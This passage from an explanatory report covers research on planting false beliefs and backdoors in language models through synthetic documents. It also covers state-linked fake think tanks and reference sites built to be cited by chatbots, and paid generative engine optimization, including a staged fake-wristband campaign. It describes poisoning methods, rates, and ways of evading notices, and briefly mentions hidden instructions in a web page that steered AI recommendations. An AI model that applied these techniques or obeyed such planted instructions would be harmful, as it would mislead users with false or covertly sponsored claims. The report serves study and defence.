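Plausibility mattered most in whether a planted claim lasted. When Slocum and colleagues challenged the model, it often abandoned claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but plausible claims about recent events held up well. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on a smaller model's internal activity to separate planted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers failed on every claim about events after the model's training data ended, and on three of the five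 about earlier events. A propagandist would therefore do best to plant a believable story about something recent, which is also what tends to fill a data void.

Models typically began to believe a planted claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, which is much higher than 250 documents. More documents helped with the least plausible claims. Thousands were needed even though these documents made up half of the fine-tuning data, but the numbers can't be used to predict how many a web corpus would require.

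Slocum and colleagues then varied the documents. With the total fixed at 40,000, greater variety hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to apply the claim in other contexts. Attributing the documents to real institutions, invented ones or none at all made no clear difference. If these results carry over to pretraining, a network that mostly republishes and translates the same stories, as Pravda does, may teach a model to repeat a claim without reasoning from it. Inventing respectable sources would add little to what the model learns, though it could still affect search rankings.

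Opening each document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false reduced belief only in the most implausible claims. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect, which they call negation neglect, in models including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. Training on documents that presented a claim as fiction still made the models treat it as true.

One false claim in the study was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won gold in the 100 metres. Adding the correct fact, that Noah Lyles won, only partly worked. Across six claims, such corrections reduced belief to 39.9%, according to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on the study. Articles that debunk a story might therefore help to teach it to a model, especially if they describe it at length and never state what happened instead. This is still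 a guess for web text, because a debunked story there usually appears alongside accurate reporting on the same subject.

Political views may spread less far than planted facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that models trained on liberal and conservative conversations shifted less on questions further from the training topics. The shift still affected the models' behaviour on a test of gender bias.

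All these studies give planted text advantages that a flood would lack. The models train on the documents after post-training, and the documents agree with one another and concern a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that such training also leaves unusual traces in a model's internal activity, which can be used to identify the subject. Slocum and colleagues found that models brought up the planted subject in answers where it didn't belong. Adding ordinary web pages and a marker to the training documents made this much rarer, but the models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model.

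*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports that models trained on one false fact also became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, though their scores on three general benchmarks stayed about the same. A few thousand pages scattered through trillions of tokens might not affect a model as strongly or have the same side effects.

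### What remains untested on large models

The largest of these models to train on planted text from the start had 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens, and learned a gibberish backdoor. The largest used to test planted beliefs this way had 7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, while the Olmo 3 mix has almost 60 times as many tokens. Slocum and colleagues found that planted beliefs were as strong or stronger in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, but only with concentrated fine-tuning at the end of training.

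The effect of post-training is a bigger gap in the evidence. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive it. The two teams that planted beliefs in pretraining followed it with supervised fine-tuning, and one added preference tuning, but neither used the long reinforcement learning that developers now give to leading models. That reinforcement learning could erase a planted belief, hide it or have no effect on it.

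The effect of contradictory evidence also needs a direct test. A researcher could plant the same number of documents for each of several claims, vary the number of pages that contradict each claim, and repeat the experiment with a larger corpus. This would show whether planted documents must make up a fixed share of the text on a subject for a model to learn a contested claim, as the simple formula predicts, or whether a fixed number of documents is enough, as the brand results hint. The planted text should also include news articles in several languages, since most of the pretraining experiments on beliefs used short questions and answers in English.

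Only a few companies can afford to test planted documents at full scale. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several rates, and check which ones survive. Developers could do the same with harmless false claims, such as a founding date for an imaginary village, and vary the number of pages that give a different date.

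## Fake think tanks and reference sites written for chatbots

Slocum and colleagues found that attributing planted documents to respected institutions made no clear difference to what a model learned from them. Looking authoritative may matter more when a chatbot searches the web, because the search system must choose among competing pages and the user may judge an answer by its sources. Both contractors for Israel and a Russian agency that works for the Kremlin have built sites that look like think tanks, fact-checkers or encyclopedias. There is good evidence that they wanted to reach chatbots, but only thin evidence that they changed chatbots' answers.

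### The Hanover Institute

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like a small American think tank, but it apparently does not exist as a legal entity, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). Its website lists no address or staff. Between 6 and 14 August 2026, the site published 124 unsigned reports totaling more than 560,000 words. Seventy-three of the reports appeared in two days. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) tested 12 of them with GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. The program rated 11 as machine-written with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence. Such programs make mistakes, but the pace of publication also suggests that a machine wrote the reports.

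A small notice at the foot of each page names the distributor as Piro, a New York media company. Piro works for the German arm of Havas, a French advertising group, which acts for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. The notice is there because the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 American law, requires people working for foreign governments to disclose that work.

All but one of the 124 headlines open with a question someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Did Israel Expel Palestinians From Their Land?" A short answer follows. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?* (2026) first says that research "does not settle" the question, then gives a statistic about what explains anti-Israel attitudes. A search system can easily copy a passage like that into an answer.

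The reports cite real institutions, including the World Bank, United Nations agencies and Amnesty International, which makes them look authoritative. The slant comes mostly from framing. Where human rights groups have accused Israel of genocide or apartheid, 20 of the reports point out that no court has reached a verdict. In 55 reports, casualty or aid figures are described as coming from "a party to the events", a caveat applied to Israeli figures as well as Palestinian ones. The reports also cite one 2022 study 454 times, across 88 of them. The study examined antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of British, French and German media, but it is cited even in reports on land registration and the death toll in Gaza. The Guardian concludes that a reader would come away thinking that little about Gaza can be established.

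The reports sometimes depart from the Israeli government's arguments. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has blamed foreign funding of American universities for hostility to Jews, but one report calls the evidence linking such funding to antisemitic incidents "weak and full of exceptions".

Piro's registration statement (2026) describes its work for Israel only as "strategic communications and media relations services", but other evidence suggests it was writing for chatbots. Piro sells a service called AI Story Optimization, which includes "content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". At first, the Hanover site also carried an unedited llms.txt file from a company called Res. These files tell AI systems what a website contains. Res helps businesses get chatbots to cite them, which is known as generative engine optimization (GEO). Its founder had registered in July as Piro's subcontractor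 on the Israeli account. Together with the headlines, this is strong evidence that Piro wanted chatbots to find and cite the reports, but weaker evidence that it was trying to influence training.

### Clock Tower X's websites

An earlier Israeli contract is more explicit, committing the firm Clock Tower X to websites and content that will deliver "GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. The Forward reports that Clock Tower X, the firm of Donald Trump's 2020 campaign manager, Brad Parscale, registered as a foreign agent in September 2025, again with Havas as intermediary.

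The firm built sites that look like separate organisations. Allyvia argues that the alliance with Israel benefits Americans, Justorium covers law, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker. Published counts range from seven to eleven sites. Most have a few hundred unique visitors a month, according to Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026).

Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* reports that the team designed the content using an imitation AI platform built by Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests. The team tested whether the platform drew on the sites when it answered questions. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure did best. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that the aim was to make a client's facts "eligible" for an answer and that nobody could persuade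 an AI system directly.

A simulation is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real services, which can be checked by comparing the pages it picks with the pages that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using the sites but declined to publish any data.

Drop Site News puts the whole contract at $46.5 million, which covers more than a few hundred blog posts. The contract calls for advertising that people see at least 50 million times a month, and the team has run a text-messaging campaign. Piro's two work orders come to $1 million and include scriptwriting and audience research.

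### Citations without a measured effect

Reporters who looked for the Clock Tower X sites in chatbot answers got mixed results. Axios searched ChatGPT using language from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any either. But when Drop Site News asked Perplexity, an AI search service, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, it answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot, which had produced most of the Pravda citations in the Manchester and Bern study, also cited the sites. Whether a site gets cited may therefore depend as much on the chatbot as on the site's content.

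Politico, which first reported on Hanover, found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the institute's articles in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism, according to CTech's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026). The questions were neutral, according to the AI Incident Database's *Piro, Inc*. Politico's story appeared on 14 August, eight days after Hanover's first reports went online, so the chatbots must have found the articles through search.

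The evidence about training is weaker. The Guardian counted 294 appearances of seven Clock Tower X sites in Common Crawl's July 2026 index. If that crawl was about as large as August's, those appearances account for roughly one page in seven million. DFRLab had found far more pages from Pravda's English site. Hanover's reports came out too late for the July crawl.

Responsible Statecraft reports that Drop Site News found many chatbots, "particularly Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini", had trained on the Clock Tower X sites. A chatbot citing a site, or the site's pages appearing in Common Crawl, doesn't establish that the model trained on it. Drop Site News also cites the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model, but that result is a poor guide to a subject with as much competing text as Israel.

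The same abundance of text should limit the sites' influence through search, at least on broad questions such as whether Israel is committing genocide. Narrower questions may fall into data voids. *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (Thakker, September 2026) describes another site that Israel pays for, IsraelFact.com, which had published at least 119 articles in a month. One is titled "Can Uncultivated Palestinian Farmland Be Expropriated?", a question that few other pages are likely to address.

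None of these reports compares a chatbot's answers with and without the planted pages. Perplexity might have answered "Yes" if Allyvia had never existed. The usual audits would miss much of the effect, because they count false claims and many of Hanover's statements are accurate. A better measure would be how often answers include caveats common in the planted pages, such as the absence of a court verdict.

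Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft, believes both operations are influencing chatbots. But he told the Guardian that "they're not changing the polls, which is what Israel actually cares about". In April the Pew Research Center found that 60% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier. Polls can't isolate the effect of a few websites, so the rise doesn't show that the sites failed to persuade anyone.

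### The contractors' defence

Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, has said that Israel hired the firm "to put accurate, sourced facts into the public record" and to counter misinformation. Parscale told the Washington Examiner that making sure AI systems have accurate information is "ethical and critical". Israel's foreign ministry denies conducting influence operations in the United States.

This defence has some merit. Governments have long published their side of an argument, and a chatbot would give a worse answer without access to the Israeli position. Market Brew's advice to use good sources and a clear structure would improve most websites.

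But a selection of accurate facts can still mislead, as the 454 citations of the Facebook study show. Hanover claims that its cited research is "peer-reviewed and academic", yet it often cites the Israeli military and foreign ministry. The defence also doesn't address the invented institute, since a government that only wanted its facts on the record could publish them under its own name. On its "about" page, quoted in 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, Hanover argues that unsigned reports are normal for institutions and that the subject attracts harassment. That might justify withholding researchers' names, but it doesn't explain why a government's reports should carry a think tank's name.

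### The Social Design Agency's plans

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Moscow public relations firm that the United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned for its influence campaigns. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, by researchers who publish as gnidaproject, attributes the Doppelgänger operation to the firm. In spring 2026, journalists obtained a set of internal SDA files. The Bloomberg report *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 of them, dated from May 2023 to April 2026.

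The files appear to be genuine. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were real, and Baker and Bengani used old internet address records to confirm that 42 websites in the leaked screenshots had existed, almost all at one Russian address. But most of the files carry no SDA logo, and Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, caution that it is often unclear whether the agency, the Kremlin or someone else wrote a given document.

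A planning document for 2026 lists eight projects. Some would only monitor politicians and other public figures on social media, but others would create sources for people and chatbots to consult. The leak also contains separate proposals for Armenia, which held a parliamentary election on 7 June. Reporters could confirm only some of what the files describe:

| Project | In the leaked files | Found online |
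|---|---|---|
| Armenian reference site | A clone of Wikipedia with invented crimes by a leading politician; 5,000 visitors a day within three months | Three sites with pages copied from Russian-language Wikipedia, which their host suspended on 9 June |
| German reference site | A database of 200,000 pages; 100 edited articles and six "trained" AI platforms a month | No site identified |
| Think tank | A site in English, with German, French and Spanish versions to follow | The English-language World Center for Strategic Studies, registered on 30 March |
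| News for Armenian voters in Russia | Articles on erevan.one to turn voters against the prime minister | erevan.one, with a hostile horoscope of him similar to one in the files |

The three Armenian sites may not be the project in the proposal, because they were registered in January and the proposal dates from April. But Baker and Bengani found two links. The proposal called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and the company that hosted one of the sites, spyurk.cyou, has an office there. Several news sites from a group that works with the SDA also credit their pictures to spyurk.cyou, although the pictures are available elsewhere.

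A clone of Wikipedia gets most of its credibility from the pages that nobody has altered. Under the Armenian proposal, editors would track which pages attracted the most readers and add their own links and text to those. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubts that such copies can last, because they lack the editors to stay up to date. Outdated pages are a serious problem for a site that needs human visitors, but a crawler can copy them as easily as current ones.

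The World Center for Strategic Studies borrows from real scholarship in a similar way. One of its lead articles summarises a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and concludes that Europe faces a political and economic crisis, although the paper does not reach that conclusion.

The German goal of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles is the clearest sign that the planners had models in mind. An outside agency can't train a commercial model, so the word probably means getting chatbots to pick up the articles. The 200,000 pages are also uncertain. Baker and Bengani write that the planners described the pages as already created, while Laine and colleagues quote a passage that places them in a database, which doesn't necessarily mean they were published. The agency also had reason to impress the officials who approved its funding.

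No reporter has shown a chatbot citing any of these sites or measured a change in chatbots' answers. CivilNet's audit later found chatbots repeating some propaganda about Armenia, but no evidence connects those answers to the SDA's sites.

### The International Burke Institute

On 25 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts very likely belonging to people in Russia. The users had used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the institute as the apparent core of the operation.

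The institute relied on other people's work for its authority. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One, about migration, was co-written by Kate Hooper for the Migration Policy Institute. The site attributed it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and used her photograph. The similar names suggest careless matching, perhaps by a machine. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the list of experts included Noam Chomsky, Francis Fukuyama, and scholars who had died before the institute existed. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor whose work appeared on the site, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no connection with it.

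Alongside the copied scholarship, the site published its own "sovereignty index", which portrayed Russia favourably, and hostile reports on France, Germany and the European Union. A reader who recognised the real articles might place some trust in the index.

The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank and argues that citations of its work by others do not prove coordination or funding. A handful of real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the Russian operators.

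It is doubtful that this operation was flooding, because OpenAI offers no evidence that the institute was writing for chatbots. The operators used ChatGPT as a writing tool and promoted the site to people on X, LinkedIn, Telegram and other platforms, mostly with little success. OpenAI does not report that any chatbot cited the institute or changed its answers because of it. An index with a number for each country would be as useful to journalists as to chatbots for quick comparisons.

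### What disclosure changes

A company registered under FARA must file copies of its agreements with its foreign client, according to the form for Clock Tower X's June 2026 filing. Piro and Clock Tower X also filed copies of their articles with the US Department of Justice and put a notice on every page. The Russian operators hid their role, and the people behind the Burke Institute posts told ChatGPT to remove any sign that a Russian speaker had written them.

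Registration let outsiders find the Hanover Institute quickly. Politico read Piro's filings and reported on the institute eight days after it began publishing. The Burke Institute had been publishing for about ten months before OpenAI exposed it, and the SDA's plans became public only through a leak. Early exposure also affected at least one chatbot's answer. When the Guardian asked ChatGPT for new research from the Hanover Institute, ChatGPT linked to four reports but warned of "significant controversy over who funds it and why it exists", with links to the Quincy Institute's reporting.

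A user who asks about Gaza without naming the institute may get no such warning. Drop Site News tested the notices by asking chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, one of the Clock Tower X sites. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli sponsor, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. The test was easy because the question named the source. Models could also be trained on the text without its notice, since the software that extracts text from web pages often discards repeated footers.

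The filings leave gaps. Havas's American subsidiary used to report what it received for the Israeli account, but it ended its registration on 31 October 2025, a week after the German company first paid Clock Tower X. The German company counts as the foreign client and doesn't have to file, so the public sees only what each American contractor reports. Hanover used to say on its website that it had no external funding. It now adds that this "was true when it was written", which is hard to reconcile with a $900,000 invoice for the project dated 30 April, more than three months before the first reports went online.

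Israel has also paid for covert work. In 2024 the watchdog group FakeReporter identified five websites tied to STOIC, an Israeli consulting firm. Michigan Public (2024) cites a New York Times report that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs was paying the firm $2 million to influence Democratic members of Congress. Hanover's notice is an improvement on that secrecy, but it is in small print beneath a report that looks independent. The wording on IsraelFact is plainer and reads "Israel pays for this site." Comparing how chatbots cite the two sites would show whether clearer wording makes chatbots more likely to name the sponsor.

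## Paying to be cited by AI

Piro, the firm behind the Hanover Institute, hired a subcontractor that does generative engine optimization (GEO), mostly for businesses. Just as companies can pay to rank high on Google, they can now pay to appear in answers from ChatGPT or Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. Some of this work is ordinary editing of the customer's own pages, and the evidence that it works is mixed. Other sellers flood the web with articles published in bulk under many names.

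### Measuring visibility in an answer

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) named the practice and tested it on an imitation answer service. For each question, the service gave the text of the top five Google results to GPT-3.5, which wrote an answer with citations. The researchers picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model edit it, and measured how much more of the answer cited that page.

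On a list of search results, a page's visibility is simply its rank. An answer mixes its sources together, so the researchers needed another measure. Their main one, for a page *c*, is

V(*c*) = Σ |*s*| e^(−pos(*s*)/*n*) / Σ |*s*|

where |*s*| is the number of words in sentence *s*, pos(*s*) is the sentence's place in the answer, and *n* is the number of sentences. The top sum covers only the sentences that cite the page, and the bottom sum covers the whole answer. The exponential term lowers the weight of a sentence from nearly 1 at the start of the answer to 0.37 at the end, on the assumption that people read the beginning more closely. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the five pages' shares add up to 100%.

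They tested nine edits on 1,000 questions:

| Edit | Average share of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | |
| Add quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| Improve fluency | 24.7% | +28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7% | +18% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% | +14% |
| Sound more authoritative | 21.3% | +10% |
| Use unusual words | 20.5% | +6% |
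| Repeat keywords from the question | 17.7% | −8% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" comes from the gain from quotations. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, reports that people often repeat the figure as a general promise of ranking high in ChatGPT. The figure refers only to the increase in a page's share of the answer when the system had already found that page. The experiment did not test whether the edits made a page easier to find or brought it more readers.

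The edits did not have to be true either. In one of the paper's examples, the language model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to a page about robots and jobs, without a source. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried some edits on Perplexity, where adding quotations raised a page's share by about a fifth. But as Martinez points out, they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them.

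### Weaker results in later tests

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) retested most of these edits on a wider range of material, including shopping, video games, news and political debate. It measured how many places earlier a model cited a page after the edit. Of 54 combinations of edit and subject, only three produced a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o-mini. None of the three involved answering questions, and no edit helped with a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding statistics moved pages down by 0.8 places on average in answers to debate questions.

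A page's position among the documents given to the model mattered far more than edits to its text. The most effective edit for shop products, adding a summary for language models at the top of the page, moved a product up by 0.36 places. Putting the unedited page first in the list moved it up by 2.77 places. A company would therefore gain more from ranking high in the underlying search than from rewriting its text.

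Puerto and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the original paper to the choice of measure, because an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it any earlier. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since quotations in the original results helped almost as much with the adjustment for position as without it. The two teams also used different models, questions and competing pages.

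Both teams gave the model a fixed set of pages. On the web, a page has to pass through earlier steps, which Martinez writes as a product:

P(cited) = P(the service searches) × P(it finds the page) × P(it cites the page once found)

An edit can make a page more likely to be cited once a search finds it, but less likely to be found. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a benchmark of 171,003 documents that includes the search step. Rewriting the body of a page there made it about 9% less likely to reach the top twenty search results and 6% less likely to be cited overall. In another study that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT answered without searching in 57.8% of runs, so no edit to a web page could have earned a citation in those runs.

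*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test, and it used real web pages and current chatbots. The researchers invented 80 brands and gave each one six product pages with the same specifications. One page kept its original text, and five GEO methods rewrote the others. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank the six. The page rewritten by CORE, a method that keeps revising a page in response to the rankings it receives, came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

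The effect was large but fragile. With equal prices, CORE won 82.5% of the time on Gemini when the researchers shuffled the links, but less than 30% of the time in either of two fixed orders. Claude, which received the same text without web access, usually ranked CORE's version last and most often preferred the original. CORE also had an advantage because its developers had tuned the pages on ChatGPT's own rankings before the test. Three of the paper's authors had helped create the method. The chatbots received the links directly, so even this test didn't measure whether they would find the pages.

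A real shop would also find the test's edits hard to defend. All five methods rewrote the customer reviews as well as the product description. One method, taken from the 2023 paper, adds statistics. A checking program flagged all 80 of that method's descriptions for numbers that the specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention".

Customers of GEO firms mostly want visitors and sales, and the evidence that GEO brings them is even weaker. Martinez describes a company website where visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after the owners edited some of the pages. Visits to the unedited pages rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. After allowing for that growth, the researchers estimated that the edits increased visits 1.8-fold, but a check against a period without edits could not rule out chance.

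A seller's own before-and-after figures are weak evidence because answers vary from one run to the next. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that a site's measured share of citations in OpenAI's SearchGPT often had a confidence interval 5 to 7 percentage points wide, so a reported gain of five points could be noise.

### When every competitor does the same

Because the shares in an answer add up to 100%, one page can gain only if others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues edited all five pages to cite more sources, the share of the page that Google ranked fifth rose by 115%, while that of the page ranked first fell by 30%. The researchers saw this as good news for small websites, which struggle to rank high. But the owner of the top page might pay for GEO and still end up with a smaller share than before anyone used it.

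Puerto and colleagues varied the number of competitors using the same method, from one in ten to all ten, and the average gain shrank steadily towards zero. When all *n* page owners use a method, the average gain must be zero however good the method is, because the ranks of *n* pages always add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. It is more informative that the gain had already begun to shrink when only a few competitors had adopted the method.

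A company may still have to pay, even if only the seller gains, because it would fall behind if it alone refused. Puerto and colleagues note that earlier research on openly manipulative methods found a prisoner's dilemma, in which each competitor does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if none had attacked.

### What the sellers offer

Academic researchers mostly study how to reword a page. According to *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026), the industry relies more on generating text with language models and distributing it across many platforms, and it judges success by whether a brand appears in the final answer. That approach fits the experimental results, because if being found matters more than wording, publishing more pages in more places gives a search system more chances to find one.

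The products range from honest to fraudulent. A seller may rewrite a customer's pages so that each answers a likely question in its first lines. It may also write a "best of" list that puts the customer first, to match questions such as "What is the best fitness tracker?" Germain's ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists parodied such lists. Other sellers plant recommendations in forums, where they look like ordinary users' opinions, or place dozens of articles on news and blogging sites. The legal scholar Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, also counts controlling a customer's reputation and intervening in the model as separate branches of the trade.

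For an investigation that Huanqiu reprinted as *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”*, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, recorded several sellers describing their work. One of them, a Mr Wang, had served more than 200 customers in a year and promised a top-three place on any platform. He said chatbots change every week, so his company has to keep publishing. Customers therefore have to keep paying. Another seller said people trust the answers because they don't know they are looking at advertising.

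The demand has created a second business in placing articles. Websites that used to earn little now publish hundreds of paid articles a day for a few dozen yuan each (10 yuan is about $1.40), according to a Mr Li, who runs a GEO software company.

### The Apollo-9 wristband

CCTV broadcast its investigation on 15 March 2026 in the 315 Gala, an annual programme that exposes companies for cheating consumers. For the programme, someone from the industry invented a fitness wristband called the Apollo-9 and bought Mr Li's software, the Liqing GEO Optimization System, from an online shop. He typed in absurd features, including "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-level battery life". The software wrote more than ten promotional articles, with invented customer feedback and a rating that put the wristband first in its industry. It then posted two of the articles from blogging accounts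 he had prepared.

Two hours later he asked a chatbot what the Apollo-9 was like. The chatbot praised the wristband's health monitoring, repeated the absurd features and recommended it to older people. Its source was one of the articles posted that morning.

This first result resembles Germain's experiment, because the planted article filled a data void. The second stage was harder, because the market is full of real wristbands with real reviews. Over three days, the software published eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review". The tester then asked chatbots to recommend a smart health wristband, without naming the Apollo-9. Two chatbots included it near the top of their lists.

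Eleven articles were therefore enough to get an invented product into answers on a well-covered subject. But CCTV did not name the chatbots or report how many it tried and how often it asked each one. Two successes would be alarming if it made only two attempts, but they might be luck if it made fifty. CCTV also had no comparison, such as answers to the same question before the articles went online, though no chatbot could have recommended a product that did not yet exist.

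Chinese media call the practice "AI poisoning", according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026). The term can mislead because the articles reached the chatbots too quickly to have done so through training.

Mr Li admitted to CCTV that planting false material was wrong. But he said that many businesses want to do it while hoping that nobody else will, which is a prisoner's dilemma, and that some pay to plant false material about their rivals. He also suggested that a large brand with an annual advertising budget of more than 100 million yuan could easily spend a few million on it.

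### Where honest clarity ends

A company that puts accurate prices and a plain summary on its own website helps readers as well as chatbots. Three tests distinguish this from manipulation: whether the claims are true, whether the author is disclosed, and whether sources that look separate are actually separate.

| Case | True? | Author disclosed? | Sources really separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company adds sourced figures to its own page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
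| A company adds made-up figures to its own page | No | Yes | Yes |
| A company pays for ten accurate reviews under ten names | Yes | No | No |
| The Hanover Institute's reports | Many are | In small print | No |
| The Apollo-9 articles | No | No | No |

Checking whether each statement is true is the easiest test to apply, but it isn't enough. *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (Chen and Zhu, 2026), a commentary by two competition-law scholars at Nankai University, describes a company that places many articles, none plainly false, that together lead a chatbot to a one-sided conclusion. Chen and Zhu would examine both the individual statements and how the company selected and repeated the material. They also caution that repetition alone doesn't make honest publicity illegal.

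Disclosure matters because people discount what a seller says about its own product. When a chatbot presents a claim from an advertisement as its own finding, readers lose that protection, even if a link shows where the claim came from.

The third test concerns false agreement. The person who demonstrated the Apollo-9 explained that planted articles should be numerous and take different angles, so that a chatbot can check them against one another. A single program had written all eleven articles, which appeared to come from eight experts, two rankings and a satisfied customer. A buyer who saw them agree would have some reason to believe them if they were independent. Making articles look independent can mislead buyers even when every article is accurate, because ten reviews from one author provide no more evidence than one.

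Martinez also requires a page to inform its readers and not give hidden instructions to the model. The survey describes an experiment in which instructions planted in a web page raised the rate at which AI systems recommended a fictional camera from 34% to 59%. This attack differs from flooding because it can work with a single page.

### Google's rules

In May 2026 Google extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate the answers in AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and AI Mode (its conversational search), as well as the ranking of links (Corbeels, *Google AI Spam Policy*, 2026). In August, site owners' reports suggested that a spam update had mainly hit machine-written pages published in bulk (Montti, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, 2026). Google then added a category for spam in user-generated content, the text that people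 post on other people's sites (Montti, *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, 2026). Planted forum posts are an obvious example.

Google does not object to optimization itself. It publishes guidance on using AI-written text within its policies, and on 3 December it updated its advice to site owners on doing well in AI search, according to Montti (2026), in *Google Updates Guidance On AI SEO With More Actionable Advice*. Whether Google considers optimization acceptable therefore depends on how and why someone published a page, which is hard to judge from the page itself.

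Southern (2026), citing a Cornell Tech paper, reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that enforcement is also difficult. Google can demote a seller's own website with little effect on anyone else, but demoting a popular forum because of a planted review would also penalize thousands of honest posts. Martinez points out that strict filters may also catch small businesses that are only describing their own products.

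A penalty from Google also has no direct effect on ChatGPT or Doubao. OpenAI, like Google, had told Germain that it was working on the problem, but that statement only acknowledged the problem and didn't set a rule that sellers could break.

### Fines in China

Chinese regulators have begun to punish sellers under existing law. On 21 May 2026, inspectors from the market regulator in Beijing's Chaoyang district visited Baifu, a GEO company. *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己* (Yang, 2026) reports that they found six award plaques on the office wall, including one for the most influential brand in China's GEO industry. Baifu had paid 2,400 yuan for the plaques, and none of the organizations named on them was legally registered.

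Baifu had also used GEO to promote itself. It published an article claiming it ranked first when people asked Doubao about GEO firms. An accompanying image of an invented AI search result showed Baifu with a score of 99.6, a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. Baifu had adapted the numbers from competitors' publicity, then paid a media broker to place the material on many platforms to raise its ranking in AI answers. The regulator fined it 50,000 yuan, about $7,000. Baifu accepted the decision but maintained that the case concerned only its own publicity and had harmed no customers.

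In October the regulator in Shenzhen fined another small GEO provider the same amount, 50,000 yuan, for working out what AI systems would pick up and inventing rankings in bulk, according to ITHome's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”* (2026). Fines of this size may not deter a busy seller, since they equal the price of a thousand placed articles if each costs 50 yuan.

Other rules deal with invented rankings more generally. On 3 June the national market regulator issued guidance on advertisements that quote surveys and statistics. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026) explain in *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷* that an advertiser can no longer justify calling itself "number one" by choosing an area smaller than a province or an industry narrower than the official classification. Pentzek (2026) reports in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* that China also has voluntary standards for the GEO trade, covering visibility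 measures, contracts, pricing and manipulation.

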